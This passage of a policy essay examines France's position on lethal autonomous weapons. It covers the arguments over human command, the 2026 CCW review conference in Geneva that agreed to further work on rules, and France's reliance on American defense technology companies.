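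Defenders of the French distinction reply that autonomy can also protect civilians. In *Ethique et systèmes d’armes autonomes*, Pelliard (2025) argues that using AI properly makes it easier to respect some principles of humanitarian law. For example, a computer that compares several sensors could notice a civilian whom a tired soldier would miss. Pelliard considers the division of roles between person and machine decisive, and notes that ethical questions arise even at low levels of autonomy.

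The senators also don't want French rules to hold back research into defenses, because some attacks, especially by large numbers of drones, may be too fast for people to stop. They say the idea of a lethal weapon no longer makes sense when one machine attacks another. The American delegation similarly objects that a binding treaty would give an advantage to adversaries who ignored it, according to *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026).

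These are good arguments for allowing automatic defenses against drones and missiles, but much weaker ones for allowing weapons that search for people, where the Red Cross proposal is strictest. French policy can answer the worry about responsibility by holding accountable the commander who set the weapon's limits. But that is fair only if the commander could foresee what the weapon would do within those limits, and de Rochegonde's account of unpredictable software gives reason to doubt that a commander could.

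### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Bannenberg's *Encadrement des robots tueurs* (2022) recounts that the convention's review conference in December 2021 failed because it gave no mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Prospects for international rules looked better in September 2026, when The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that all 128 member states had agreed on a document that could lead to them.

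The next review conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide whether to open negotiations. Ifri's editorial *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), published outside Focus stratégique, examined the balance of power before the conference and France's options. France could push for a binding treaty, as about 100 countries were doing, or accept weaker language to keep the major arms producers involved.

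A report in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, backed a resolution in favor of negotiations, while senators warned against adding many new rules.

The conference ran over into Saturday morning. Russia had objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to hold much of the discussion informally. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the CCW works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. According to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, the final text provides for two more years of work on new rules but does not settle whether they will be binding.

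The verb was also a compromise. Some countries refused to "negotiate" an instrument but agreed to "elaborate" one, according to Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026). The chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

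Thöni said the coming talks would have to specify which weapons humanitarian law could prohibit and which weapons states could only regulate. France's two categories fit that approach well, but other states may press France to define human command more strictly than its senators do.

Russia or the United States could still block a treaty in 2028. Some observers want states to be ready to negotiate outside the CCW, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions. France would then have to decide whether to accept limits that its main rivals and its most powerful ally had refused.

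### Dependence on American companies

In the meantime, France has to decide whose technology it will use. Ifri's two 2026 studies of the defense technology industry deal with this question, though neither appears as a numbered Focus stratégique issue. The February study, by Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, is a Memo from Ifri's technology center. Ifri lists the September study, *Le virage militaire de la tech*, under the broader heading of Études.

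Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde argue that sovereignty increasingly depends on software, including the ability to combine data from many sensors and act on it. They see a sign of this shift in the December 2024 partnership between Palantir, which makes data analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Both companies came from outside the traditional American arms industry and now compete with it for a defense budget of about $900 billion.

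Ifri's *Le virage militaire de la tech* describes how Silicon Valley returned to military work after years of publicly keeping its distance. Google, Meta, Anthropic, Palantir and Anduril all have contracts with the Pentagon. Europe has a smaller group of tech companies doing military work, including Mistral AI, Quantum Systems and Helsing, which is an Ifri donor. According to the study, this shift could weaken states' sovereignty and upset the democratic balance, particularly in Europe, which still relies heavily on American digital infrastructure.

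*Silicon Valley and War* (2026), in Ifri's journal *Politique étrangère*, describes large technology companies as decisive actors in the war in Ukraine and asks how freely states can make decisions when they depend on these companies. A French commander might have full legal authority over a weapon but be unable to use it properly if a foreign supplier withdrew the software or cloud service it relies on.

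A fast follower is especially exposed to this risk, because buying from the American leaders would often be the quickest way to catch up. De Rochegonde's fourth line of effort, building a European industry, is meant to avoid that dependence, but it takes longer and needs steady orders. France has obtained €15.1 billion through SAFE, the European Union's defense loan program. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, France plans to spend €490 million of that on drones and nothing on AI.
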